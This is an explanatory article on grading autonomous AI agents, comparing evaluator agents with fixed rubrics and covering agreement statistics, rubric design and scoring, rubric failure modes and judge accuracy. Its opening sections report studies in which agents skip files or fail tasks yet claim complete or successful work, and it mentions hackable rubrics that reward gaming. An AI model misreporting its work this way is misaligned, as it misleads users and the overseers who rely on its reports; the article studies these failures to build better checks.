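# Evaluator agents and fixed rubrics for scoring the work of autonomous AI agents

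## What are the two designs, and are they alternatives?

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, calling tools, reading what they return and picking its next action without waiting for a person. Such agents write software, compile research reports and handle customer requests. They finish work faster than people can check it, so developers use other language models as graders. In one design, a second agent inspects the finished work, for instance by opening the files or running the program. In the other, someone writes a list of requirements in advance, and a model marks each one as satisfied or not.

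### Why a finished task list is not a measurement

A talk at the 2026 AI Engineer Europe conference described a pipeline whose work needs grading. A user asks for something broad, such as a clone of the workplace chat application Slack. An initializer agent turns the request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests, and creates a progress file, a code repository and a start-up script. A coding agent then builds the features one at a time. The pipeline was built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which found that the applications often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone tried to use them.

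The pipeline itself produces the flags. A measurement has to differ when the work differs, but a flag might not.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far agents' reports depart from what the agents did. They gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of tool calls. All the files fitted into every model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the models had room to read everything. A file counted as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled the user, either by claiming a complete review (409 reports) or by not mentioning the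 gap (213 reports). The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

The log shows only whether the agent did what it reported. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, instead compared agents' claims with the state of the database. In simulated customer service, agents asserted success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs, where a simulated user could verify the result independently. Failures were a minority of runs. Of all 9,876 runs, 616 ended in a false claim of success, which is the kind of run a check exists to find. On AppWorld, a benchmark of personal-app tasks, coding agents built on older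 models such as GPT-4o recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs for which they recorded any status.

Self-assessment can fail even when the requirements are easy to check. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a task with five countable requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and a text of 40 to 80 words. The rate of false progress was zero when a separate model judged the work and 0.50 when the worker judged its own, because the worker accepted every claim without checking it against the specification. The experiment was small, with three repetitions per condition.

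Self-reports can also err by omission. In one configuration in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents had to emit progress markers. A missing marker ended 22.7% of runs early, while a premature claim of completion ended only 1.6%. The paper concludes that a model's report of its own progress helps with diagnosis but is unsafe as the sole authority when recorded events can establish the same fact.

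### The terms

This section uses a task from DevAI to define its terms. DevAI is a set of 55 AI-development tasks published with *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). In this task, a user asks for a script that generates images with hidden text. The script should follow a specified blog post and be saved in a specified folder, the images should be 1080p, and control images should hide the word "FUTURE".

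The **worker** is the agent, or the pipeline of agents, that receives this request. The **artifact** is what it delivers, here a script and a folder of images. The **trajectory** is the record of the worker's actions, the tool outputs and, if the developer kept it, the worker's reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a booking agent may end its transcript by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A **process score** rates how well the worker carried out the steps, and an **outcome score** rates whether it met the user's goal.

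A **criterion** is one checkable requirement, such as "the images have 1080p resolution and are in the results folder". A **rubric** is the set of criteria for a task, together with the rule that turns the verdicts on them into a score, though some papers use "rubric" for a single criterion. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) name four properties of a rubric for language models: its criteria are explicit, they have a stated structure, they divide into independent units, and a grader can verify each one separately and reproducibly. They also distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions.

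A **judge** is any language model that scores a worker's output. A **single-call judge** reads the material it receives and answers in one model call, without tools. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the work, C is the context that comes with it (instructions, a rubric, perhaps a reference answer or part of the log) and ŷ is the verdict. Whatever the verdict rests on has to be in x, in C or in what the model learned during training. A single-call judge that receives the image script and a list of file names can confirm that the files exist. It cannot confirm their resolution, or that a viewer could make out the hidden word.

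An **evaluator agent** gathers its own evidence over several steps. In the survey's notation, the judge keeps a state sₜ that holds the work and everything it has found so far. A policy π selects an action aₜ, such as opening a file; the action returns an observation oₜ; and an update u adds the observation to the state:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

For the image task, the agent could open an image, read its dimensions, look for the word and run the script again. When the inspection ends, a final function turns the last state into the verdict. You et al. use a somewhat broader definition that goes beyond evidence-gathering. They also include a judge that reconsiders its verdict after reading another judge's objections, even if it never inspects the artifact, but they exclude several copies of a judge that only vote.

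### From chat answers to agents

Model judges first scored chat answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had models compare two answers, score one answer alone, or grade an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but judges also favoured answers because of their position on the page or their length. A chat reply is only text, so a judge that can only read is at no great disadvantage. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) traces the next steps, first to groups of models that debate a verdict and then to judges with tools and memory. Zhuge and colleagues applied a tool-using judge to coding agents, whose work consists of files and running programs. You and colleagues now list such judges in medicine,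 law, finance and education, and code execution and search were the most common tools among the 34 tool-using judges they examined. Judging standards changed over the same years. Chen and colleagues place the move from overall impressions to explicit criteria in the period up to 2023, and the use of criteria to guide training as well as evaluation in 2023 and 2024.

### Two separate choices

Evaluator agents and rubrics are not mutually exclusive by definition. The definition of a rubric does not specify who applies it, and the definition of an evaluator agent does not specify where its standard comes from, so a developer has to decide both.

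A program, a single model call or an agent can apply the standard. A program works if the test can be written as code. SWE-bench Verified, an example Anthropic gives, gives agents reported issues from public Python projects and then runs each project's test suite. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop computer, uses scripts that inspect files, settings and databases after the agent has stopped. A single model call is enough when applying the standard takes some understanding but all the evidence is in the text. Smyth and colleagues registered their planted defects before any run, then gave a model the registry and the worker's report and had it mark each defect as reported or missed. The model could accept a paraphrase, which a string-matching program would reject. An agent is useful when the evidence lies outside the text. *ShellBench* (2026), a set of 100 everyday computer tasks,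 uses code tests for ten tasks and a judge agent for the other 90. The judge inspects the submitted file or application and grades one yes-or-no criterion per turn.

Evaluation systems differ in when they set the standard. In *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style workflows, a model drafts each rubric from the task's instructions before anyone evaluates an output. The same 2,308 criteria then apply to every agent, so the standard cannot adapt to a particular piece of work. The chat judges of Zheng and colleagues had no criteria specific to the question and worked out what made one answer better while comparing the two. Evaluation Agent, a system for testing image and video generators that You and colleagues describe, adapts even more during evaluation. It examines one aspect of the output, chooses the next based on what it found, and stops when it has enough evidence.

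| Who applies the standard | Standard set before the work | Standard set while looking at the work |
|---|---|---|
| A program | SWE-bench Verified: the project's test suite decides | A new test that an evaluator devises during its inspection and then runs |
| A single model call | Smyth and colleagues: a model compares the worker's report with a registry of planted defects | Zheng and colleagues: a model picks the better of two chat answers |
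| An agent with tools | *ShellBench*: an agent inspects the result against yes-or-no criteria | Evaluation Agent: an agent chooses the next aspect to test from its findings so far |

The upper right cell is a borderline case because a program cannot revise its own test. A model or a person has to write the new test, and the program only runs it.

The columns are also less sharply divided than they look. DREAM, a system in the same survey that grades research reports, derives fact checks for a particular report and settles them after the report is written but before the checking starts. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model proposes new criteria after each round of runs, with instructions not to repeat those so broad that nearly every run triggered them. Because the criteria change between rounds, scores from different rounds are hard to compare.

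An evaluator agent can also choose its own way to test fixed criteria. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge enters a simulated world as one of its characters and decides how to test criteria that were written in advance. It might ask the agent under test for a coffee and watch whether the agent fetches one. The verdict can be pass, fail or insufficient evidence, and if the evidence is insufficient, the judge can plan another test.

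Many current systems combine an evaluator agent with a fixed rubric. ShellBench does, and so did Zhuge and colleagues, whose judge agent checked workers against 365 requirements that came with the tasks. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes an evaluator that starts from the declared requirements of the task. If the task was to export a document, the evaluator confirms that the PDF exists, opens it and compares the contents with the source. For each verdict, it must report the evidence, the remaining uncertainty and the operations it performed. In a later version of Anthropic's software pipeline, the worker and the evaluator negotiate what "done" means for a piece of work before the worker writes any code. One such agreement, for a game-level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the running application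 as a user would.

Combining the two makes sense because they address different errors. Tools such as database access supply evidence missing from the transcript. A rubric can require that a refund reached the customer, but a judge that sees only the transcript cannot check whether it did. Setting the standard before the work begins keeps the judge from choosing a definition of success to fit what the worker produced, an error that database access does not prevent.

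A fixed standard can reject good solutions, because whoever writes it cannot foresee them all. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written after it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution served the user better. Whether that should count as a failure is debatable, and an airline might well think it should, but the test's fixed criteria did not allow for any other judgment.

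A comparison between an evaluator agent and a fixed rubric can be hard to interpret. If one judge has tools and forms its own standard while the other reads a transcript against written criteria, a difference in accuracy could come from the tools or the criteria. To measure the effect of either, a test has to change only that one.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdict with a **gold label**, the human verdict on the same item. Gold labels also contain errors. Each pair of the three experts who graded DevAI disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts before the group debated them and reached a consensus.

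The obvious statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and people give the same verdict, but it can be high even when the judge is useless. Suppose people grade 100 items and find that 80 pass and 20 fail. A judge that passes everything, such as a worker that ticks every box on its own task list, agrees with them on 80% of the items but detects none of the failures.

**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, state the formula as

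κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if both graders kept their overall pass rates but assigned their verdicts independently. People pass 80% of the items and the judge passes 100%, so pₑ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This equals the observed agreement, and kappa is 0.

A judge that is right on 90% of the satisfied items and 90% of the failed ones passes 72 of the 80 satisfied items and 2 of the 20 failed ones, 74 in all. Observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, so kappa is 0.256 / 0.356, or about 0.72.

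The **false positive rate** is the share of failed items that the judge passes. **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the judge's accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on failed items.

| | Passes everything | Right on 90% of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | about 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 10% |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the right number for choosing a judge, because it tracks how well the judge preserves differences between workers. If a worker truly satisfies a share x of its items, the judge reports

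y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x),

where TPR is the share of satisfied items that the judge passes and FPR is the false positive rate. A true difference between two workers therefore shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. With the 90% judge the factor is 0.8. Workers with true scores of 80% and 60% come out at 74% and 58%, still in the right order but 16 points apart instead of 20. A judge that passes everything has a factor of zero and reports 100% for both.

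They also object that kappa depends on the mix of items. The same 90% judge's kappa rises to 0.80 on a set with 50 satisfied and 50 failed items and falls to about 0.43 on one with 95 satisfied and 5 failed, while its balanced accuracy stays at 90%. Kappa is still useful when the gold labels are unreliable, since it treats both the judge and the human as graders who may be wrong. Balanced accuracy takes the human verdict as the truth. The false positive rate is worth reporting separately because balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit a developer for whom an undetected failure is far worse than an unnecessary second look.

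Older results can look weaker when agreement is measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, instead of as a raw percentage. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, the chat benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, and found that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably does not explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, so if the kappa includes them, ties explain some of the drop. Kappa also varied widely between benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness instead of preference.

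## How is a rubric written and turned into a score?

The DevAI tasks came with their requirements already written. More often, a developer starts with a request, some policy documents and perhaps a few earlier attempts, and has to decide what the work must satisfy, how to word each requirement so that a judge can check it, which requirements are essential, and how to add up the verdicts. Each decision can change the score that the same work receives.

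### Where the criteria come from

Chen and colleagues sort rubric criteria by where they come from. Some follow from the task, including expectations the user never stated, since a request rarely contains everything its author expects. Some come from observing what models get wrong, and others from outside standards such as statutes or financial guidelines.

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI agents, has tools that draw on all of these. In the basic procedure that Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* describes, a developer supplies the agent's instructions or reference documents, and a language model drafts the criteria and gives each a weight. The developer can add traces, which are recorded trajectories from real use, but cannot use traces alone. That restriction makes sense because a trace shows what an agent did, not what it should have done. Microsoft's example is a six-criterion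 rubric for a restaurant-booking agent. One criterion covers the restaurant's rules: dinner service runs from 17:00 to 22:00, parties have at most eight people, and customers can book up to 30 days ahead.

In November 2026 Microsoft added criteria for single test cases, which a model drafts from reviewers' notes on traces. Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who notes that a response explained how to request a refund but left out the 30-day deadline. Because the note describes one response and the agent's next version will word its answer differently, Foundry turns the note into a requirement that any response to this request state the deadline. If the reviewer also wrote out the correct answer, Foundry keeps it word for word and evaluates responses against it separately. Microsoft advises people to review the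 generated criteria before using them.

A criterion of this kind catches a known failure when it recurs, but not failures that no reviewer has seen. Reviewers see only a small share of an agent's work. In Microsoft's own example, a team read 50 of the week's 10,000 conversations.

Rubrics for safety policies need criteria for both forbidden actions and refusals of allowed requests. Microsoft (2026) scores the two separately. If a rubric listed only prohibitions, a booking agent that refused every request for account details would get full marks, because it would never disclose another customer's data.

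### Making a criterion checkable

The refund reviewer might have asked for a response that "explains the refund policy clearly". Two judges could then disagree about the same response, because the criterion doesn't define "clearly". They would have little room to disagree about whether the response states the 30-day deadline, but a response can state the deadline and still confuse the customer. A developer who cares about clarity must either add criteria, such as requiring the steps to appear in the order the customer must take them, or accept a rating that depends on the judge's taste. Microsoft's booking rubric includes one deliberately vague criterion, "general quality", for whatever the other five don't cover. It carries 5 of the 31 weight points, or 16%.

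A criterion also has to specify what the judge should check the work against. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-research tasks from Ohio State University and Amazon, tests whether an answer meets the user's requirements and whether the pages it cites support its claims. To check a price, the judge reads a saved copy of the cited page. The benchmark excludes tasks with words such as "good" or "effective" in their requirements. It also excludes most tasks that ask for the cheapest item or a complete list, since one cited page cannot establish that nothing cheaper exists.

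Each criterion should contain one requirement, so that a judge does not have to decide how to score work that satisfies only part of it. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much bundling requirements affects scores. They took medical chat benchmarks whose criteria often read "all of the following" or "at least one of the following", divided each bundle's points equally among its parts, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Suppose a three-part bundle is worth 6 points. If all three parts are required and an answer satisfies two, it earns 0 points before the split and 4 after. If any one part is enough and the answer satisfies one, it earns 6 points before and 2 after.

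Scores moved in the directions this arithmetic predicts. HealthBench Professional has 525 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. On the conversations with bundles, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and the judge, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. A more lenient judge would have raised scores in both cases. Across the whole benchmark, scores changed by a few points, and six models kept their ranking. On LiveMedBench, the effect was less than one point. On MentalHealthBench, where more than half of the "at least one" bundles were penalties, splitting raised scores instead.

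A developer who only wants to know which model is best could ignore shifts like these, but they would matter to one who releases an agent when it reaches a fixed score.

Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark writers to divide a criterion's points among its parts, though they acknowledge that the original rule may be what the physician meant. For example, if any of three treatments is appropriate, an answer that recommends one of them deserves full marks. A judge can check the parts one at a time, which makes its verdicts easier to inspect, without the points being divided. The scoring rule can still require all the parts or accept any one.

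### Adding up the verdicts

The simplest rule is a weighted average. In Foundry's version, the judge gives each criterion a rating rᵢ from 1 to 5, the developer gives it a weight wᵢ, and the score is

S = Σ wᵢrᵢ / (5 · Σ wᵢ).

Microsoft works through a case in which a customer asks for a table for 12 and the agent books it, although the limit is eight.

| Criterion | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
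|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises what the customer wants | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Uses the booking tool correctly | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Enforces the restaurant's rules | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Collects the necessary information | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Communicates clearly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| General quality | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 31 | | 55 |

The score is 55/155, or 0.35. The default threshold is 0.5, so the agent correctly fails, but only because the judge lowered the rating on every criterion, mostly for the same mistake. If the judge had given a 1 for enforcing the rules and a 5 for everything else, the score would have been 135/155, or 0.87. If it had also given a 1 for tool use and general quality, the agent would still have passed with 0.59. The threshold is also more lenient than it looks, because a rating of 1 on every criterion gives 0.2, not 0, and 0.5 corresponds to an average rating of 2.5 out of 5.

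Weights also shift when a criterion does not apply, because Foundry drops it from the sum. If a customer only asks about opening hours, the criteria for enforcing rules and collecting information might not apply. The first criterion's share would then rise from 29% (9/31) to 41% (9/22).

An average lets strengths make up for a failure that should be decisive. Microsoft lists this "compensation masking" among the problems that companies had with weighted ratings. Its Foundry platform now also offers a checklist in which every applicable check must pass.

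All-or-nothing scoring prevents success on some criteria from making up for failure on others, but it discards most of the information when the list is long. If a worker satisfies each of 34 independent criteria 98% of the time, it satisfies all of them only about half the time. *Mind2Web 2* reports both all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores. In 2025 the best system, OpenAI Deep Research, averaged 0.54 with partial credit and completed 28% of the tasks perfectly. On a subset of 30 tasks, people averaged 0.79 and completed 54% perfectly. Three other systems tied at 0.26 with partial credit but completed between 6% and 11% of the tasks perfectly.

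Some criteria matter only if an earlier one is met. If a task is to find a certain paper and then its first author's email address, the address is useless if the paper is wrong. *Mind2Web 2* marks such items as sequential, so when one fails, the judge skips the items that follow and they score zero. DevAI's requirements also have prerequisites.

The benchmark combines these ideas in a rule that it calls gate-then-average. The rubric is a tree. Each leaf is a yes-or-no check with a score of 0 or 1, and each node above the leaves gets its score from its children. Rubric writers mark a child as critical if its failure should fail the parent. For a node v with critical children K(v) and non-critical children N(v), the score is

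- s(v) = 0, if any u in K(v) has s(u) < 1;
- s(v) = (1/|N(v)|) · Σ s(u), summed over the u in N(v), if every critical child scores 1 and v has non-critical children;
- s(v) = 1, otherwise.

One task requires five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. The budget is a critical child of the root, and the five pieces are non-critical children. Each piece has its own checks underneath. The wardrobe's checks are all critical because a wardrobe that meets only some of the requirements is of no use to the customer. The wardrobe therefore scores 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

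If the answer stays within the budget and gets three of the five pieces right, the gate is open and the root scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.6. If the answer exceeds the budget, the root scores 0, even if all five pieces are right. Staying within the budget earns no points itself. The table compares this rule with a plain average that counts the budget as a sixth item.

| | Within budget, three pieces right | Over budget, three pieces right | Over budget, all five right |
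|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of six items | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-then-average | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The gate has to score exactly 1, so a critical child whose own children average 0.9 has the same effect as one that fails completely. Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes, because a wrong verdict on the budget can reduce the score to 0, while a wrong verdict on one piece of furniture changes it by only 0.2. Deciding whether a requirement should be a gate means judging what the user would accept. Someone who receives five suitable pieces that together run slightly over budget could leave one out, and might still find the answer useful.

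A program can apply whichever scoring rule the developer picks. Microsoft's *Let the LLM Judge, Let Code Do the Math* (2026) recommends this for estimating the size of a piece of work, with the model answering a checklist and code computing the number. The developer can then change a weight without running the model again.

### Building the Mind2Web 2 rubrics

The *Mind2Web 2* rubrics have 50 nodes on average, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603. People wrote and revised the tasks, and at least two other people validated each task by completing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then drafted each rubric as a Python script. The model received the task, guidelines for rubric design, a list of common mistakes and instructions for two ready-made tools. The Extractor pulls names, prices and links out of the worker's answer, and the Verifier checks a single claim, either by simple logic or against the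 cited page. Both tools use OpenAI's o4-mini.

The drafts needed extensive correction, first by the model and then by people. Each script was run automatically on a real answer, and any error messages went back to the model until the script worked. The model then checked its own rubric against a checklist over several rounds. Next, annotators inspected every script and usually had to rework the rubrics that mixed sequential and parallel criteria. Finally, they ran the scripts on answers from six randomly chosen systems and, as instructed, corrected only serious errors, to avoid fitting the rubric to those six answers. Creating the tasks and rubrics took at least 1,000 hours of human work, nearly eight hours per task.

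The paper calls the finished script a judge agent, although the script, not the model, determines the sequence of checks.

The paper reports a 99% correctness rate for these judges. To measure this, the researchers sampled 15 tasks and took two answers to each, from different systems, that they had not used when revising the scripts. They excluded answers that had failed completely. One evaluator, who knew the tasks but had not worked on the judges, first read the 15 rubrics and agreed with all of them, with small reservations about partial credit in two. The evaluator then made the leaf-level checks by hand, and 35 of the 720 verdicts differed from the judge's.

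An experienced developer of the judges reviewed those 35 disagreements with the evaluator and attributed 27 to human error. Of the other eight, three were mistakes by the Verifier, and four arose because the automatic download had missed the relevant text in a collapsed part of a web page. In the last case, two cited sources gave different years, and the researchers did not count it against the judge. That leaves 7 errors in 720 verdicts, or 99.03% correct.

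Before the review, the judge and the evaluator agreed on 685 of 720 verdicts (95.1%). The correction is plausible, since people tire when they check hundreds of small facts, but the developer reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistake that the judge and the evaluator shared still counts as a correct verdict. The person who settled the disagreements had also helped to build such judges. The corrected figure pools satisfied and failed items, so it gives no false positive rate. It also describes single checks rather than whole scores, and seven errors spread over 30 answers could have affected the scores of up to seven answers.

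### Criteria drift

The annotators changed the *Mind2Web 2* rubrics after seeing real answers, even though they already had the task, the guidelines and a complete draft. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed similar changes in a study of nine practitioners and named them criteria drift. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria, asks a person to grade some outputs, and then selects the automatic checks that best match those grades. Grading outputs changed the very criteria that the practitioners needed for grading. They wanted to add criteria when they met a kind of failure they had not anticipated, and they reinterpreted existing ones based on what the model tended to produce. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen.

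Any standard fixed in advance has this difficulty. The usual solution is to fix the standard after a trial period but before the runs that count. Microsoft advises developers to run a new rubric on a small sample and compare the scores with their own judgement before using it at scale. *Mind2Web 2* went further by drawing its trial answers from six systems, which makes the rubric less likely to favour one system's habits. It also kept other answers aside to test whether the revised rubric still worked.

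Drift continues after the rubric is in use, because later workers will fail and succeed in new ways. Jaloza (2026), in *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, argues that domain experts should keep refining reusable rubrics, since a set of reference answers covers only some of what an agent might produce. To keep new scores comparable with old ones, a developer can save the old outputs and have the judge grade them again under each new wording, which takes little effort. Replacing the human grades takes more. If people graded 200 outputs under the old wording of a criterion, the developer can no longer use those gold labels to test a judge that applies the new wording.

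A grader's standards can also drift within one sitting, making the gold labels inconsistent. If a person interprets a criterion differently by the hundredth output than at the tenth, a judge that applies one standard throughout will disagree with some of the labels without being wrong. A simple precaution is to recheck the early grades at the end.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

A trial run can show that scores look wrong, but it may not show why. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the faults that rubrics can have. Three experts wrote critiques of rubrics from five collections, which covered instruction-following, coding, creative writing and research reports. GPT-5.2 proposed a first set of categories from those critiques, and the experts revised the set over four rounds and 85 rubrics until nothing new turned up, ending with eight failure modes. The examples here apply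 them to a booking agent.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The wording depends on taste, with no objective anchor | "Replies in a pleasant tone" |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | "Confirms the date, the time and the number of guests" |
| Ungrounded | The judge must check a fact but has no source or limits for it | "Gives the correct opening hours", with no list of hours |
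| Misaligned or rigid | The item tests the wrong thing or demands more than the task does | "Completes the booking in two messages" |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something that the task requires | Nothing about the limit of eight guests |
| Hackable | A worker can score highly without doing better work | A point for every detail repeated to the customer |
| Low signal | Good and bad work get nearly the same score | Only items that every agent passes |
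| Redundant | Several items reward or penalise the same thing | The guest limit appears under both rules and tool use |

Qi and colleagues group the first three as failures of reliability because they make verdicts inconsistent. Rigid and missing criteria are failures of content, meaning that the rubric does not match what it should measure. The remaining three make the score less useful.

In the final round, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. They agreed most on low signal (0.86) and least on non-atomic criteria (0.54). Rubrics with more faults tended to produce verdicts that contradicted human preferences, but the correlation was weak (0.16).

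People and models made different mistakes in writing rubrics. The experts labelled 63% of the human-written rubrics as misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of the model-written ones. The model-written rubrics more often contained subjective wording (87% against 53%) and bundled criteria (60% against 26%). The samples were small and came from different collections with different tasks, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Qi and colleagues recommend having a model draft the rubric for broad coverage and an expert refine it, which is roughly the process used in *Mind2Web 2*.

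Checking rubrics automatically is much harder than applying them. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for the faults, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.86 for subjective wording but 0 for hackable rubrics. Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for faults in the HealthBench Professional rubrics. One model called 1.6% of the rubrics hackable and another called 41.9%, and the average kappa between models was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. The same models agreed closely on whether an answer satisfied a criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, so agreement among judges is poor evidence that a criterion is worth applying.

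A review of a rubric's wording can miss bad weights. In a later version of their paper, Qi and colleagues compared the weights in 60 human-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. Of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, 10 gave more credit to the criteria that the panel rated less necessary. The researchers also deliberately moved weight from essential to inessential criteria without changing the text. Only one of the 17 quality measures they had developed responded to the change, and it could not identify which criteria had the wrong weight.

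## How accurately does a single model call apply a written criterion?

Even a clear criterion produces a wrong score if the judge misreads the work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs of one output and one criterion. The judge reads each pair in a single call and answers yes or no.

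### The RuVerBench test

Of the pairs, 1,615 come from deep research, in which an agent searches the web and writes a long report. The judge reads the question and the finished report, which averages about 7,100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The other 843 come from coding agents working on a software project. For these, the judge reads the whole trajectory, which averages about 49,400 tokens, and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered across dozens of steps.

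Two groups of people, one hired and one internal, labelled every pair independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers rechecked each disagreement before setting the gold label. The labelling took about 500 hours.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied / failed pairs | 631 / 984 | 698 / 145 |
| Best judge (balanced accuracy) | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
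| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Median of the 18 models | 90.0% | 79.3% |

Raw agreement would be misleading for the coding pairs, because 83% of them are satisfied.

The best judges are about as accurate as the human reference, which is the average score of the two groups against the final labels. The two groups differed widely on coding, where the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the internal group 86.2%. The comparison slightly favours the people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their shared answer became the gold label. A mistake they both made was therefore scored as correct for them and as an error for any model that got it right. However, taking the best of 18 models favours the models, and a developer who picked a typical one would get a much weaker judge for coding.

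Under Collot and colleagues' formula, a true difference of 10 points between two workers appears as about 8 points when the judge's balanced accuracy is 89.4%, and as about 6 points when it is 79.3%, the median for coding.

Every model except the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse on coding than on research. The drop was 2 points for GPT-5.4 and more than 18 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the longer and more tangled trajectories in coding. That is plausible, but the two sets also use different kinds of criteria, and the experiment did not vary length alone. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer judges may well do better.

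Real rubrics are likely to be harder to apply than the criteria in this study. Before labelling, the researchers removed about 6% of the source criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information that gave no date or source to check against. They also removed criteria that depended on taste or combined several independent conditions. Qi and colleagues found that those faults were common in the rubrics they examined.

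### Where the judges go wrong

Peng and colleagues read through the strongest models' errors and found two main types. In the first, partial satisfaction, the judge treats some of the required evidence as all of it. Weaker models make the same error. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion.

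The second type is requirement expansion, in which the judge adds a requirement that is not in the criterion. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described GitHub's filters for code that matches public sources, because the report never explicitly called the filters a necessary mitigation.

Some errors fit neither description well. In one example, condensed from a real case, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant refuses, but its refusal reveals an instruction it was supposed to keep hidden. The criterion asks whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The judge passes the response because it kept the key secret, which the criterion doesn't ask about.

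Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions rather than the models' ability. The human annotators had nine decision rules, including one that a criterion is satisfied only if there is positive evidence for it. The judges had a much shorter prompt. For coding, their instruction was to fail work that clearly violated the requirement or did not follow it when it applied, which is less clear about how to score a trajectory that contains no evidence either way.

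Changing the prompt did not help consistently. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt, which required explicit and complete satisfaction, and a flexible one, which accepted equivalent wording. On coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, although Kimi was the strongest of the six models in this experiment. The experiment used a fifth of the benchmark. If that subset has the usual mix of labels, it contains only about 29 failed coding pairs, so a few changed verdicts can move a score by several points.

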